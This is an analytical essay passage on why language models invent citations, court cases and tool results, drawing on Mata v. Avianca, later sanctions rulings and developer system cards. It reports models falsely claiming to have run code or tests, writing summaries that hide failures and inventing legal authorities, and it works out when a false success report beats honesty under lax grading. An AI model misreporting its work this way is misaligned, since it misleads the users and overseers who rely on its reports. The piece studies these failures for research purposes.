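None of these audits changes what a model gains by stopping early. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) comes closest. It asks four models without search tools to produce reference lists under constraints such as a limited range of years or the breadth of a survey article. But a narrower request doesn't reward a model for leaving references out. The paper also has a useful third category for references that its checks can neither confirm nor classify as fabricated.

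The missing experiment would give one model the same topics under two scoring rules, both stated in the prompt. One rule would reward a full list of ten references. The other would give 1 point for each real work, subtract 3 for each invented one, and give 0 for each blank. Under the second rule, a list of six real works and four invented ones would score −6, while the six real works alone would score 6.

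Researchers would then look up every entry and count the real and invented works separately. If the second rule removed most of the invented works and few of the real ones, the model could tell them apart and had been padding its lists to fill the quota. If both fell by the same proportion, the model could leave entries out but couldn't tell which were invented, as the recall account would predict. If neither fell, the model either had high confidence in the invented works or couldn't stop once it had begun the list. Asking it in a new session who wrote each invented work would help separate those two possibilities.

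The topics should range from famous to obscure, because a model that has learned 50 papers on a subject can list ten without inventing any. The cost would be modest, since Xu and colleagues paid about $800 for 22,800 requests. A more expensive version would involve training two copies of a model, one under each rule, and then asking both for references without mentioning a score. Only that version would show whether rewards in training cause models to invent references for ordinary users.

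## Invented cases and quotations in court filings

Opponents in a lawsuit have more reason than readers of a scholarly article to look up the sources cited, and a judge can make a lawyer explain where those sources came from. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made invented citations famous, opposing counsel looked up the citations and the judge made the lawyer explain them, so the record includes some of the lawyer's prompts as well as ChatGPT's inventions.

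### Asking for cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. The research service at Schwartz's firm covered few federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine.

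Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) quotes several of the prompts. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant". ChatGPT described the law in general terms and concluded that bankruptcy did pause the time limit for suing, but it cited no cases. It supplied the invented cases after he wrote "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases".

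ChatGPT's knowledge of the law was the same for all of these prompts, so rare facts alone can't explain why the inventions began when they did. The request for cases required names and citations. ChatGPT had also taken a position by then, so snowballing may have contributed. The broad version of the incentive account fits too, because a rater can see at once whether an answer to "show me more cases" contains any, but may not look them up. A single conversation isn't enough to separate these explanations.

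ChatGPT may also have had no real case to cite. Avianca's lawyers replied that Mata had cited no existing authority for his argument about bankruptcy. If no court has held what the user wants, falling back on a famous case doesn't help, and the model should say that it knows of no such case or warn that the argument may be wrong.

### What the invented opinions got right

When Avianca couldn't find the cases, Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated, including judges' names, docket numbers and facts. The lawyers later admitted that six of the decisions did not exist.

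The best-known invented case is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, cited as 925 F.3d 1339, or page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. That page is in the middle of a real decision about something else. The New York State Bar Association's *New York State Law Digest* (2026) describes this as a common pattern, in which the citation given for an invented case leads to a real case with a different name, court and subject.

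Castel's order identifies what actually appears at nine of the false citations, six of which are in the *Varghese* opinion. The order gives the real case's year for eight of the nine, and each matches the year ChatGPT gave. The court matches in five of the nine.

Publishers number the volumes in order, so a model can learn which volumes go with which years, much as it learns spelling. It can't work out from any pattern whose names are on page 1339. The invented citations therefore match volumes to years correctly but get the names wrong, as the rare-facts account predicts.

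Two of the nine look more like failures of recall, because they give the names of real cases.

| Case | Real citation | Citation in *Varghese* |
|---|---|---|
| *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* | 516 U.S. 217 (Supreme Court, 1996) | 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Circuit, 2008) |
| *In re BDC 56 LLC* | 330 F.3d 111 (2nd Circuit, 2003) | 330 B.R. 466 (New Hampshire bankruptcy court, 2005) |

Both citations have the right volume number, but everything after it is wrong. Each series has hundreds of volumes, so two matches are unlikely to be luck. ChatGPT seems to have recalled "516", followed it with the wrong series, and then given a court and year that fit volume 516 of that series. If so, one failure of recall produced several errors, because each later part of the citation had to fit the text before it.

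The opinion is much less consistent over longer stretches. *Varghese* starts as a claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, after the airline denied him boarding on an overbooked flight. His bankruptcy is first under Chapter 7 and later under Chapter 13. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". Snowballing would be expected to produce a consistent false story, and this one isn't consistent, although newer models are much better at keeping a long text consistent.

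*Varghese* also cites six real cases by their correct names and citations, but they don't contain the words it quotes or don't support the point it cites them for. Three of them are Supreme Court decisions, whereas all six invented cases that the lawyers filed were supposedly decided by lower courts. This would be expected if the model had learned the most-cited decisions well enough to reproduce their citations, but another possible explanation is that Schwartz would have been more suspicious of a Supreme Court case he had never heard of.

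### Asking whether the cases were real

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". It replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases.

He gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. His first affidavit suggested that these answers had misled him before he submitted the cases to the court. He later said he asked only after Castel had threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the truth. Castel held the changing story against him and fined him, his colleague and their firm a total of $5,000.

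This was a single question with one right answer, like the question about Kalai's birthday, and ChatGPT could easily have replied "I can't check". The narrow version of the incentive account therefore applies more directly here than to the request for cases. Binary grading makes answering either "yes" or "no" better than abstaining, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT chose "yes".

The phrase "the other cases you provided" suggests that Schwartz was continuing a conversation in which ChatGPT had presented the cases as real, so it may have answered "yes" because that was consistent with its earlier text. Asking in a new session would have removed that influence, but might not have produced the right answer, since models are often poor at recognising invented references even when someone else shows them the list.

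### Real cases, false words

Volokh (2026), a law professor's report on *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, quotes a ruling against a New York lawyer who filed two briefs citing numerous cases that don't exist. The court fined her $2,500. It did not count a citation as "fabricated" if the citation arguably contained a typographical error, as when the case exists and supports the point. This is close to the earlier distinction between works that don't exist and real works with wrong details.

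In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark suit in the same federal district as *Mata*, 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist, according to Katherine Polk Failla's February 2026 *Opinion and Order*. A lawyer for another defendant also found that eight real cases did not contain the words quoted from them.

Steven Feldman, the lawyer who filed the brief, said he had put it through three rounds of review by AI programs, including a citation checker, and suggested that the review had introduced the errors. Failla didn't believe him. She concluded that AI had generated the false citations and that he had never properly checked them.

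Three effective checks would also have been unlikely to miss 14 invented cases. If each round independently caught 80% of them, fewer than one in 100 would get past all three, so a brief left with 14 would have started with about 1,750. Either the reviews didn't happen as he described or the programs weren't reliably looking up the cases.

Feldman's later filings are more informative about causes. When the court ordered him to explain himself, he contrasted his conduct with that of the lawyers in *Mata* and quoted from Castel's decision. The quotation isn't in the decision, but Failla found the exact words in a 2023 article about *Mata* on a law firm's website. She concluded that AI had produced the citation.

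If she is right, the model attributed real words to the wrong source. It may have memorised the article or found it through a search, but either way it had access to a real text about a very well-known case, so rarity is a poor explanation. The error also doesn't look much like a guess made to avoid saying "I don't know", because the model had accurate material and got only its source wrong.

Another of his briefs cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast* in an argument about New York consumer law. Feldman had meant a different *Himmelstein*, a 2021 decision by New York's highest court that he had cited correctly before. A real *Himmelstein v. Comcast* exists, but it concerns credit reporting and has a different citation. The brief gave the case two citations, one for a trial court and one for an appeal, and both led to unrelated decisions. Failla again concluded that AI was responsible. The model seems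 to have confused two cases that share a surname and then filled in citation details it didn't have, because the format requires them.

After this third filing with false citations, Failla entered judgment against Feldman's client.

### Asking a model to fix its quotations

In a Louisiana case, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors, then filed the result without reviewing it. According to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the judge found seven quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. On May 18, 2026, he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

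Asking a model to "correct the errors" assumes that each quotation has a correct version and that the model can find it. If Claude had the text of the decisions, it could check the quotations against them, but otherwise it could only write new ones from memory. It's unclear from the report whether Claude had the text, or whether the seven were newly invented or left over from the draft.

Quoting a sentence exactly from memory is harder than summarizing it because every word has to be right. If errors were independent, a model that recalled each word with 98% probability would reproduce a 30-word sentence only about 55% of the time, though it could still get the meaning right every time.

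A model that is unsure of a quotation can still cite the case and paraphrase it without quotation marks. The reader loses very little, so false quotations are a good test of the broad version of the incentive explanation. If raters prefer quoted authority and don't check it against the decision, training rewards keeping the quotation marks. But if models keep them even when the reward clearly favours a paraphrase, the more likely cause is that they fail to detect that their memory of the wording is inexact.

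Removing a false citation doesn't always remove the falsehood. In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. The court found that this was no correction, according to a guide from a company that sells legal data (Vaquill, 2026). Similarly, if a model trained to leave out doubtful cases still writes "courts have consistently held", it has kept the claim and removed the part that a grader could most easily check.

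Judges' staff have made similar mistakes. The law firm Dechert's newsletter *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order by a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent appellate decision, misidentified the parties, contained invented excerpts from legislation and attributed declarations to fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool. The court's file contained the names of the parties and witnesses, so if the tool had access to that file, the wrong names contradicted its input and did not result from missing knowledge. The newsletter doesn't say what the clerk gave the tool.

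### Counting the cases

Charlotin's database of court decisions on hallucinated material listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) had reported a worldwide total of 712 less than ten months earlier.

The legal website LawDistrict examined 3,609 errors and found that 53% were invented cases, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026).

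These shares depend on how people count. The database's entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, although the lawyers admitted to six. The totals match Castel's order if the other four are the wholly invented cases cited inside *Varghese*. The seven misrepresentations would then include *Zicherman* and *In re BDC 56*, whose names are real but whose citations are false. An audit of scholarly references that required every detail to match would count those two as fabricated.

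The recorded shares also depend on which errors people notice. Anyone can discover an invented case by looking up its citation, but they have to read a real case to discover that a filing misrepresents it. If opponents and judges noticed 60% of invented cases and 20% of misrepresented ones, the recorded shares of 53% and 26% would mean that filings contain about three misrepresented cases for every two invented ones.

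The database contains only errors that somebody caught. This is especially a problem for testing the incentive account, which predicts that training leaves behind the errors that are hardest to catch. Because the database is most likely to include errors that are easy to detect, it can't show whether models make fewer of them.

Misrepresentations also don't necessarily come from a model. In a 2025 case about IBSpot.com, the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places where a motion relied on authorities that didn't support the point, came from the wrong jurisdiction or were quoted inaccurately. Lawyers can make all of these errors without AI. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* observes that an invented case is more likely to come from AI than from a person. Invented cases are therefore stronger evidence about models than misrepresentations, even if they are not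 the most common error.

The database usually doesn't identify the model either. By Vaquill's count, the entry for the AI tool is "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers. About 57 entries list ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 list a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT's lead may reflect only how many lawyers use it.

Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contain no errors, or contain errors that no one notices. As with invented references in published papers, a rising count of known cases needn't mean that models have got worse. People who represent themselves account for 885 of the American entries, and their numbers could grow quickly as chatbots make it easier to write a brief.

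### Tests with a denominator

Controlled tests avoid this problem because researchers choose the questions and count both right and wrong answers. In the best-known early test, *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked four models specific questions about randomly chosen federal cases. The hallucination rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. These models are long out of date, so the rates don't describe current models, but the pattern of errors is still useful.

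The models did better on Supreme Court cases than on cases from federal trial (district) courts, and better on prominent cases than on obscure ones. Audits of scholarly references found a similar pattern. Neither result shows whether the errors come from rare facts, failed recall or weak checking.

The researchers also asked questions with false premises, such as why a judge had dissented in a case in which the judge had not dissented. Models often accepted the premise and supplied a reason. Rarity alone does not explain these errors, since a model that knew little about the case could still answer well by questioning the premise.

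Later tests examined research tools that retrieve real legal documents before answering. According to the UNC Law Library, Magesh and colleagues reported in 2025 that such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Their definition of hallucination included answers that cited a real source for a claim it didn't support, so these figures don't measure how often the tools invented cases.

Retrieval should help most when a model lacks a fact, because it can supply that fact. It helps less when the model misreads the document, for example by reporting a losing party's argument as the court's decision. It also doesn't guarantee that a cited case exists. In November 2026, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quoted a *Guardian* report that a British prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response generated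 during an internet search.

### When the question assumes that a case exists

"Beyond the Mirage" notes that invented cases often favour the user who asked for them, and suggests that models may be more likely to give a wrong answer than to admit ignorance. That would explain why a model answers, but not why the answer favours the user. A simpler explanation is that Schwartz asked only for cases that supported his side. Lawyers also have no reason to file an invented case that hurts their client, so the invented cases in court filings would tend to favour the user even if models invented cases for both sides equally often.

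Requests like his differ from the birthday question because everyone has a birthday, but not every legal argument has a supporting case. The best answer may be that no such case exists, which is a claim about the law and not an abstention. Observation 1 is only about abstaining, so it doesn't settle whether a model should name a case or deny that there is one.

That depends on the questions in the test. Let f be the probability that no supporting case exists, and g the probability that the model would name a correct one if there were any. If the grader gives 1 point for a correct answer, naming a case is worth (1 − f) × g on average, while saying that none exists is worth f. Naming a case scores higher when

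(1 − f) × g > f

Suppose that g is 5%. If 2% of a test's questions have no supporting case, naming a case scores about 0.049 points on average and saying that none exists scores 0.02. If 40% have none, naming a case scores 0.03 and saying that none exists scores 0.40. Both tests use binary grading, but the second strongly favors saying that no case exists, which is the answer Schwartz needed.

Tests made up almost entirely of answerable questions could therefore teach a model to accept the premise of a request, even if they did not penalise abstention. The narrow version would have to be extended to cover this, since both the choice of questions and the scoring would be at fault. Adding questions with no valid answer might reduce invented cases even if the credit for "I don't know" stayed the same.

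A direct test could use legal points that specialists have already researched, some with supporting cases and some without. For each point, researchers would ask one neutral question ("Does an airline's bankruptcy extend the time limit?") and make one request that assumes the answer ("Give me cases holding that it does"). They would check every case in the replies and compare the base model with the assistant trained from it, giving both models the same examples in the prompt.

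If both models invent many more cases in response to the second wording, the wording is enough to cause fabrication without a reward. If the difference is much larger in the assistant, post-training has made the model more willing to accept the premise, as the broad version predicts. If the wording makes no difference and the models invent cases mostly on obscure points, then rare facts or failed recall are better explanations.

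Misread cases need a separate test. When a user supplies a decision and asks for a summary, the model does not need to draw on parametric memory, so a false summary is not a failure to abstain from recall. Incentives could still contribute if graders prefer a decision that clearly supports the user to one that supports him only in part. To test this, researchers could give a model the same decision twice, asking first for a neutral summary and then for support for the user's position. If the model reports the holding correctly in the first answer and distorts it in the second, it can read the case, and the request for support causes the distortion. If it makes the same mistake both times, it has probably misunderstood the decision, and more credit for saying "I don't know" would do little unless the model could recognise its misunderstanding.

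## Invented results and unperformed steps in agent traces

A model can read a court decision's holding instead of recalling it if the decision is in its context window, the text it can draw on for its next token. AI agents can likewise read tool results instead of recalling them for most of a task. After each tool call, software adds the result to the context window, and the model then makes another call or writes its final report. By the end, the window usually contains every call and result, but many users read only the report.

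Suppose a user asks an agent to check the gravel measurements of Hanna Verrick, the invented hydrologist, and write up the findings with sources. The agent's report could be false in at least four ways.

| Error | Invented example | What the trace contains |
|---|---|---|
| An invented tool result | The program that estimates gravel volume crashes. The agent reports a volume of 412 cubic metres. | An error message |
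| A claimed step that never happened | The agent says it repeated the estimate with a second method. | No second run |
| A false summary of a real result | The agent says the program passed all 40 tests. | 37 passes and three failures |
| A citation that the page does not support | The agent cites a web page as evidence that dams halve the supply of gravel. | The text of the page, which doesn't mention dams |

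An agent that reports a volume after a crash is guessing at a missing result, much as a chatbot guesses a birthday. But when an agent reports 40 passes, contradicting a result it could have copied, guessing from memory doesn't obviously explain the error.

### What the grader looks at

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable outcome. For example, software runs hidden tests on the program an agent has written, and gives 1 point if they pass and 0 if they fail. An agent that fails therefore scores 0 whether it admits the failure or hides it. Whether hiding a failure helps the agent depends on what the grader checks.

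SWE-bench, a benchmark for software patches, runs hidden tests on each patch but doesn't grade the agent's report. If a patch has a 40% chance of passing, the agent's expected score is 0.4 whether it reports "I couldn't run the tests" or "All tests pass". The narrow version of the incentive account therefore predicts that agents will be careless about their reports, not that training will push them towards false ones.

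The incentive is different if a human rater or a language model reads the report and decides from it whether the task succeeded. Suppose an agent has failed, an honest report scores 0, and a believed claim of success scores 1. The grader inspects the trace in 10% of cases and takes away 1 point for a false claim. Lying then has an expected score of

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8

More generally, let h be the credit for an honest report of failure, b the penalty for a false claim that the grader catches, and d the chance of catching it. The false report scores higher when

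d < (1 − h)/(1 + b)

The table shows how often the grader has to catch false reports before honesty scores at least as well.

| Penalty for a caught false report | No credit for admitting failure | Half credit for admitting failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 10% | 5% |

This is the earlier calculation about doubtful claims, with the probability that the claim is true set to zero and some credit added for honesty. Observation 1 depends on the chance that a guess, such as a birthday, is right. If an agent writes "I ran the tests" without having run them, the claim is false and can never earn a point from a grader who checks everything. The agent has a reason to write it only under the broad version, in which graders miss falsehoods. That reason can be much stronger than the one for guessing a birthday, because an undetected false report can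 earn the full score for a task instead of a 1-in-365 chance of it.

Training could also strengthen false reports by accident. Reinforcement learning typically makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including sentences that contributed nothing to the success. If a model writes "I double-checked this by running the code" and its answer is right, it becomes more likely to write that sentence again, even if it ran no code. The effect would average out if the sentence were equally common in failed attempts, but not if models tend to write it when they are confident and their confident answers are more often right.

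### Claims to have run code

Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI models, published the best-known examples in April 2025. A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run Python code without a tool for doing so. When users questioned this, it often added details, such as having used a laptop outside ChatGPT.

Transluce suggested that rewarding correct final answers may have taught the model to guess when it couldn't do the work. Another proposed cause doesn't involve rewards. The system discarded o3's private reasoning after each turn, so when a user asked how the model had reached a number, the evidence was no longer in the context window. That made the question more like one about a stranger's birthday, though the model could still have answered that it had no record of its method.

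Halstead and Westover describe a similar failure in o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. They ask the model for the result of some code and tell it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They report that models sometimes claim success on requests beyond their abilities, and that a reasoning model's private reasoning frequently shows the deception to be intentional. They think this behavior might be a predictable result of deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules before they answer, but they also list other hypotheses and experiments that could distinguish between them.

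A LessWrong post, *Why is o1 so deceptive*, discusses an example closer to fabricated citations, in which a user asked OpenAI's o1 for references. The post points out that o1 would say, if asked, that the user wanted real references, and hypothesizes that OpenAI trained o1 to give plausible answers. This fits the broad version, but the argument has a gap, because a model can correctly report that the user wants real references and still be unable to distinguish its real references from its fake ones. The post also offers two further conversations as weak support, which is a fair description of them.

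Some false reports are hard to explain as attempts to please a grader. One o3 user reports that the model claimed to have needed a whole weekend to read documents it had processed in 36 seconds. Few users would prefer a response that claims to have taken that long. But people do write sentences like this about their work, and a model that imitates human reports will produce them unless post-training removes the habit. The same may be true of "I re-ran the calculation and got the same numbers". People usually write that sentence after re-running a calculation, but it reads the same when no calculation was re-run.

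Useless claims are not evidence for the incentive account if it predicts them as well as useful ones. It might predict both, as a defender could argue, because a reward for sounding diligent could also lead a model to make claims that help nobody.

### Missing images and broken tools

Developers can test for invented results by giving a model tasks it can't complete and checking whether it claims a result anyway. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes such tests of GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, made every call to a browsing tool return an error, and set impossible coding tasks. It also estimated how often the model was deceptive in ordinary use, meaning its answer misrepresented its reasoning or actions.

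| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had elicited deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Missing image, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Browsing tool that returns only errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

The missing images produced the largest change. OpenAI found that some of the prompts had strict requirements such as "Only output an integer", and concluded that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction over abstaining. An integer can't tell the user that the image is missing, so an honest reply would have broken the user's rule. GPT-4.1 was in a similar position when Niimi asked it for five references in a fixed format.

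This explains only part of the increase. The rate rose by about 55 percentage points with the strict format and by 20 points with the lenient one. The format made no difference for GPT-5.1. The newer model therefore seems both to follow format instructions more closely and to be more likely to answer without an image.

Both changes are compatible with the broad version of the incentive account. A program can check whether a reply is an integer without checking whether the user attached an image, so a reward for obeying format instructions would favour an invented number over a sentence saying the image is missing. But OpenAI doesn't say what changed in training between the two models, and comparing two finished products can't isolate the effect of a reward.

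Rare facts can't explain these answers, since no amount of training data would let a model infer the contents of a chart it hasn't received. The recall account explains them better, since the models Nguyen and colleagues tested also often answered when a necessary document was missing.

False answers were much less common when the browsing tool returned an error than when an image was missing. A reward for always giving an answer would not by itself predict a difference this large. The difference is possibly because the model can read about the failure in the error message, whereas nothing in the text marks a missing image. If so, some of the false answers occur because the model doesn't notice that the image is missing. The comparison is loose, because the two tests use different questions.

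The 25.6% figure for coding tasks may overstate how often GPT-5.2 made false reports. In some of these tasks, the request didn't match the codebase, and the model tended to write the whole codebase from scratch. OpenAI calls this arguably benign because the model made a real attempt instead of claiming success without one.

The low rate in ordinary use doesn't contradict the high rates in the tests, because most ordinary requests give an agent no failure to conceal. If 2% of ordinary requests contained a step that the model couldn't perform, and it misreported 80% of those steps, the overall rate would be 1.6%. The 1.6% rate in ordinary use also covers several behaviours, including lies about tool results, fabricated citations, overconfident answers, and claims to be working in the background.

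OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) tracks similar behaviours by having the newer model rewrite the last reply in conversations with GPT-5.2. One category is called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", a behaviour OpenAI had earlier found in GPT-5.1. The name suggests that a model can call a tool to avoid having to cite sources. Training could encourage this if a grader counts tool calls without checking what they were for. OpenAI treats the replay mainly as a check for large regressions, because the original conditions are difficult to reproduce.

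### Summaries of someone else's failures

False summaries are the clearest case of a model misreporting facts it was given. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model summarises a ready-made transcript of a coding session that contains failures a user could easily miss, such as failed tests. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency's account of the system card for Claude Fable 5, Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

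The model didn't do the work in the transcript, so it had no failure of its own to conceal. Sonnet 4.6's high rate therefore looks more like a general habit of writing favourable summaries, or of missing what went wrong, than a calculated lie. Training on tasks where graders accept a good summary without reading the log could produce that habit. So could imitating human-written summaries, which often leave out small failures.

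The drop to 4.6% shows that models of this kind can do much better when they have the facts in context, but not which change caused the drop. Fable 5 is more capable and may simply read long transcripts more accurately.

Another Anthropic test comes closer to distinguishing models that misread evidence from models that notice a problem but don't disclose it. The model receives defective data and code that hides the defects, for example by counting bad measurements as zero. It fails if it notices the problem and reports the resulting numbers anyway. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8 never did this. A model that fails has read the evidence correctly, so reading it better wouldn't prevent the failure.

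Developers increasingly measure these errors separately. For example, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that Anthropic's automated audit of the model counted invented inputs, disclaimed tool results and important omissions as different faults. It also reports that Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty.

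Progress on honest reporting may not extend to factual questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 also hallucinated facts slightly more than Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall.

A model that abstains less can be more accurate and also make more errors. In an invented example, an older model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 40, while a newer one gets 60 right and 12 wrong and declines 28. Binary grading favours the newer model, as the incentive account would predict. But if a correct answer earns one point, any penalty below five points per error also favours it, because it gets ten more questions right and only two more wrong. A rise in hallucinations alongside a rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the reward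 was badly designed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the model's improved alignment to changes ranging from the composition of its pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning. Evidence that better grading had reduced false reports would support the incentive account, but the improvements OpenAI describes mostly concern security and staying within authorised limits, and it doesn't separate the effect of grading from that of the other changes. The card's hallucination figures are also hard to interpret. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), complained that the card doesn't even give the number of items in its internal hallucination test.

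### Which citation errors survive a search

A model with search should not need to recall a reference, so any remaining errors are evidence about other causes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested search-enabled versions of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash by giving them the title and first author of each real paper and asking for a BibTeX entry, a structured reference that software can read.

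Of about 23,000 fields, 83.6% were correct, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly correct, 1.8% were fabricated and 1.0% came from a different work. The 1.8% is probably too high, because a language model assigned the labels, and when a person rechecked 158 fields marked as fabricated, only 98 kept that label. The rechecked sample included fields from later experiments.

The study doesn't measure how often search prevents an agent from inventing a work, because every paper existed and the user supplied its title. When the model knew which work to look for, its errors were mostly corrupted or missing details. Of the 1,372 entries with an error, 65% had only one or two wrong fields. The model took three or more fields from another paper in only 14 entries.

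Accuracy fell sharply for less familiar papers. The table gives the share of correct fields.

| Model | Highly cited papers | Rarely cited papers | Papers from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 81.4% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.4% | 77.8% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1% | 86.8% | 83.4% |

The models searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, so failing to search doesn't explain most of the errors. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93.2% for highly cited papers to 41.4% for recent ones. The prompt included the first author's surname, which was all the scoring required for the author field, yet a fifth of the entries for recent papers still failed on that field. In some of these, the model may have given no author.

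Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search, often finding the right paper but then rebuilding its entry from memory. If so, the models are failing to use evidence in their context window. However, Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that the companies' search tools don't show whether a model copied a field or reconstructed it.

One of their own checks points to another cause. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026. Memory can't explain the drop, because all the papers appeared after the model's training data ended. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute it to how recently search engines had indexed the papers. For very new work, the correct page numbers may never have been in the context window.

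The study also tested clibib, a tool that fetches references directly from publishers' and libraries' records. When GPT-5 and Claude could use it during the search, their accuracy rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but 4.8% of the fields they had previously got right became wrong. When the models were instead given their old entry and the official record and only had to reconcile the two, this figure fell to 0.8%. With this second method, the share of completely correct entries across all three models rose from 50.9% to 78.3%.

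Rao and Callison-Burch infer that searching and revising at the same time overloads a model. That may be right, but the model also had to find each paper in the combined version, whereas in the reconciliation version the researchers' software looked it up by an address or identifier they already had. The models also wrote every entry from scratch in the combined version, so some correct fields could have changed by chance.

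In another experiment, Szeider (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately vague descriptions of 104 computer-science papers. With web search alone, 28.2% of its bibliography entries were perfect, compared with 82.7% when the system exported the database record without having the model rewrite it. Many of the errors seem to arise when a model rewrites a record it has found.

These mistakes are hard to explain as guesses that a reward encouraged, because copying the correct page number from the search results would score at least as well as giving a wrong one. Careless grading could explain why the models weren't trained to copy accurately, but it wouldn't push them toward the wrong number.

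The missing fields are also evidence against a strong preference for completeness. The models left out more than five fields for every one they invented, even though a rater can see a blank more easily than a false page number. Claude omitted the most fields (13.8%), and GPT-5 fabricated the most (2.2%). But the models most often omitted issue numbers and DOIs, which people often leave out of BibTeX entries, so the omissions may come from imitating those entries rather than from caution.

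The incentive account has better evidence for citations that point to a real page but don't support the claim. Raters who behave like the voters in Search Arena would reward a research agent for attaching a source to every sentence, whether or not the source was relevant. The BibTeX study measures only whether references are accurate, not whether the cited works support a claim.

Overall factual accuracy doesn't measure whether an agent's citations support its claims. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking, with browsing, had a hallucination rate below 1% in five areas, including legal questions and academic essays. The grader was a language model that searched the web for factual errors. If an agent makes a true statement but cites an irrelevant page, such a grader may find nothing wrong.

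The models mentioned at the start that fabricated URLs had real search results to copy from. A reward for visible sources could explain the made-up links, but so could the same poor copying that produces wrong page numbers. Poor copying should produce addresses that closely resemble ones in the search results, while an agent that adds links to look well sourced should also attach them to claims for which it found nothing.

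### Misreading, carried-over errors and reward

A long trace gives an agent many chances to misreport something, even if it isn't rewarded for doing so. Failed tests may take up a few lines among thousands, and the agent writes its report at the end, where Yang and colleagues found that some models' summaries were least faithful.

Specific statements in an agent's earlier text can also mislead it. Agents often begin with a plan, such as "fix the bug, run the tests, update the notes". If the agent skips the tests but follows the plan when writing its report, it will report that the tests ran. A premature "that should work now" after a first repair can have the same effect. Exposure bias could make such errors more likely, but a single misleading sentence is enough to cause one.

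The direction of an agent's errors helps to tell whether misreading or reward caused them. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of misreading each of 40 test results, regardless of the outcome. With 37 passes and three failures, it should report about 1.85 false failures and 0.15 false passes on average. If its errors are nearly all false passes, random misreading can't be the main cause. Pretraining could also produce this pattern, because people report successes more often than failures, and so could the agent's own optimistic plan.

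To narrow this down, researchers could copy the trace up to just before the agent reported "all tests pass" and ask the same model, "Which tests failed?" If the answer lists the three failures, the model can read the log, and the problem lies in how it writes reports. If the answer is that none failed, a stricter penalty for false reports would help only if it also taught the model to read the log more accurately.

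To find out whether rewards cause the problem, developers could train two copies of an agent on the same coding tasks. They would reward one copy only for passing hidden tests, and the other only on the judgment of a grader who reads nothing but the final report. If false reports increase only in the second copy, the reward for a convincing report is responsible. If they increase by the same amount in both, the likelier cause is something both kinds of training do, such as lengthening traces or reinforcing sentences about checking because they accompany successful work. If they increase in neither, the habit probably came from the base model or an earlier stage of post-training.
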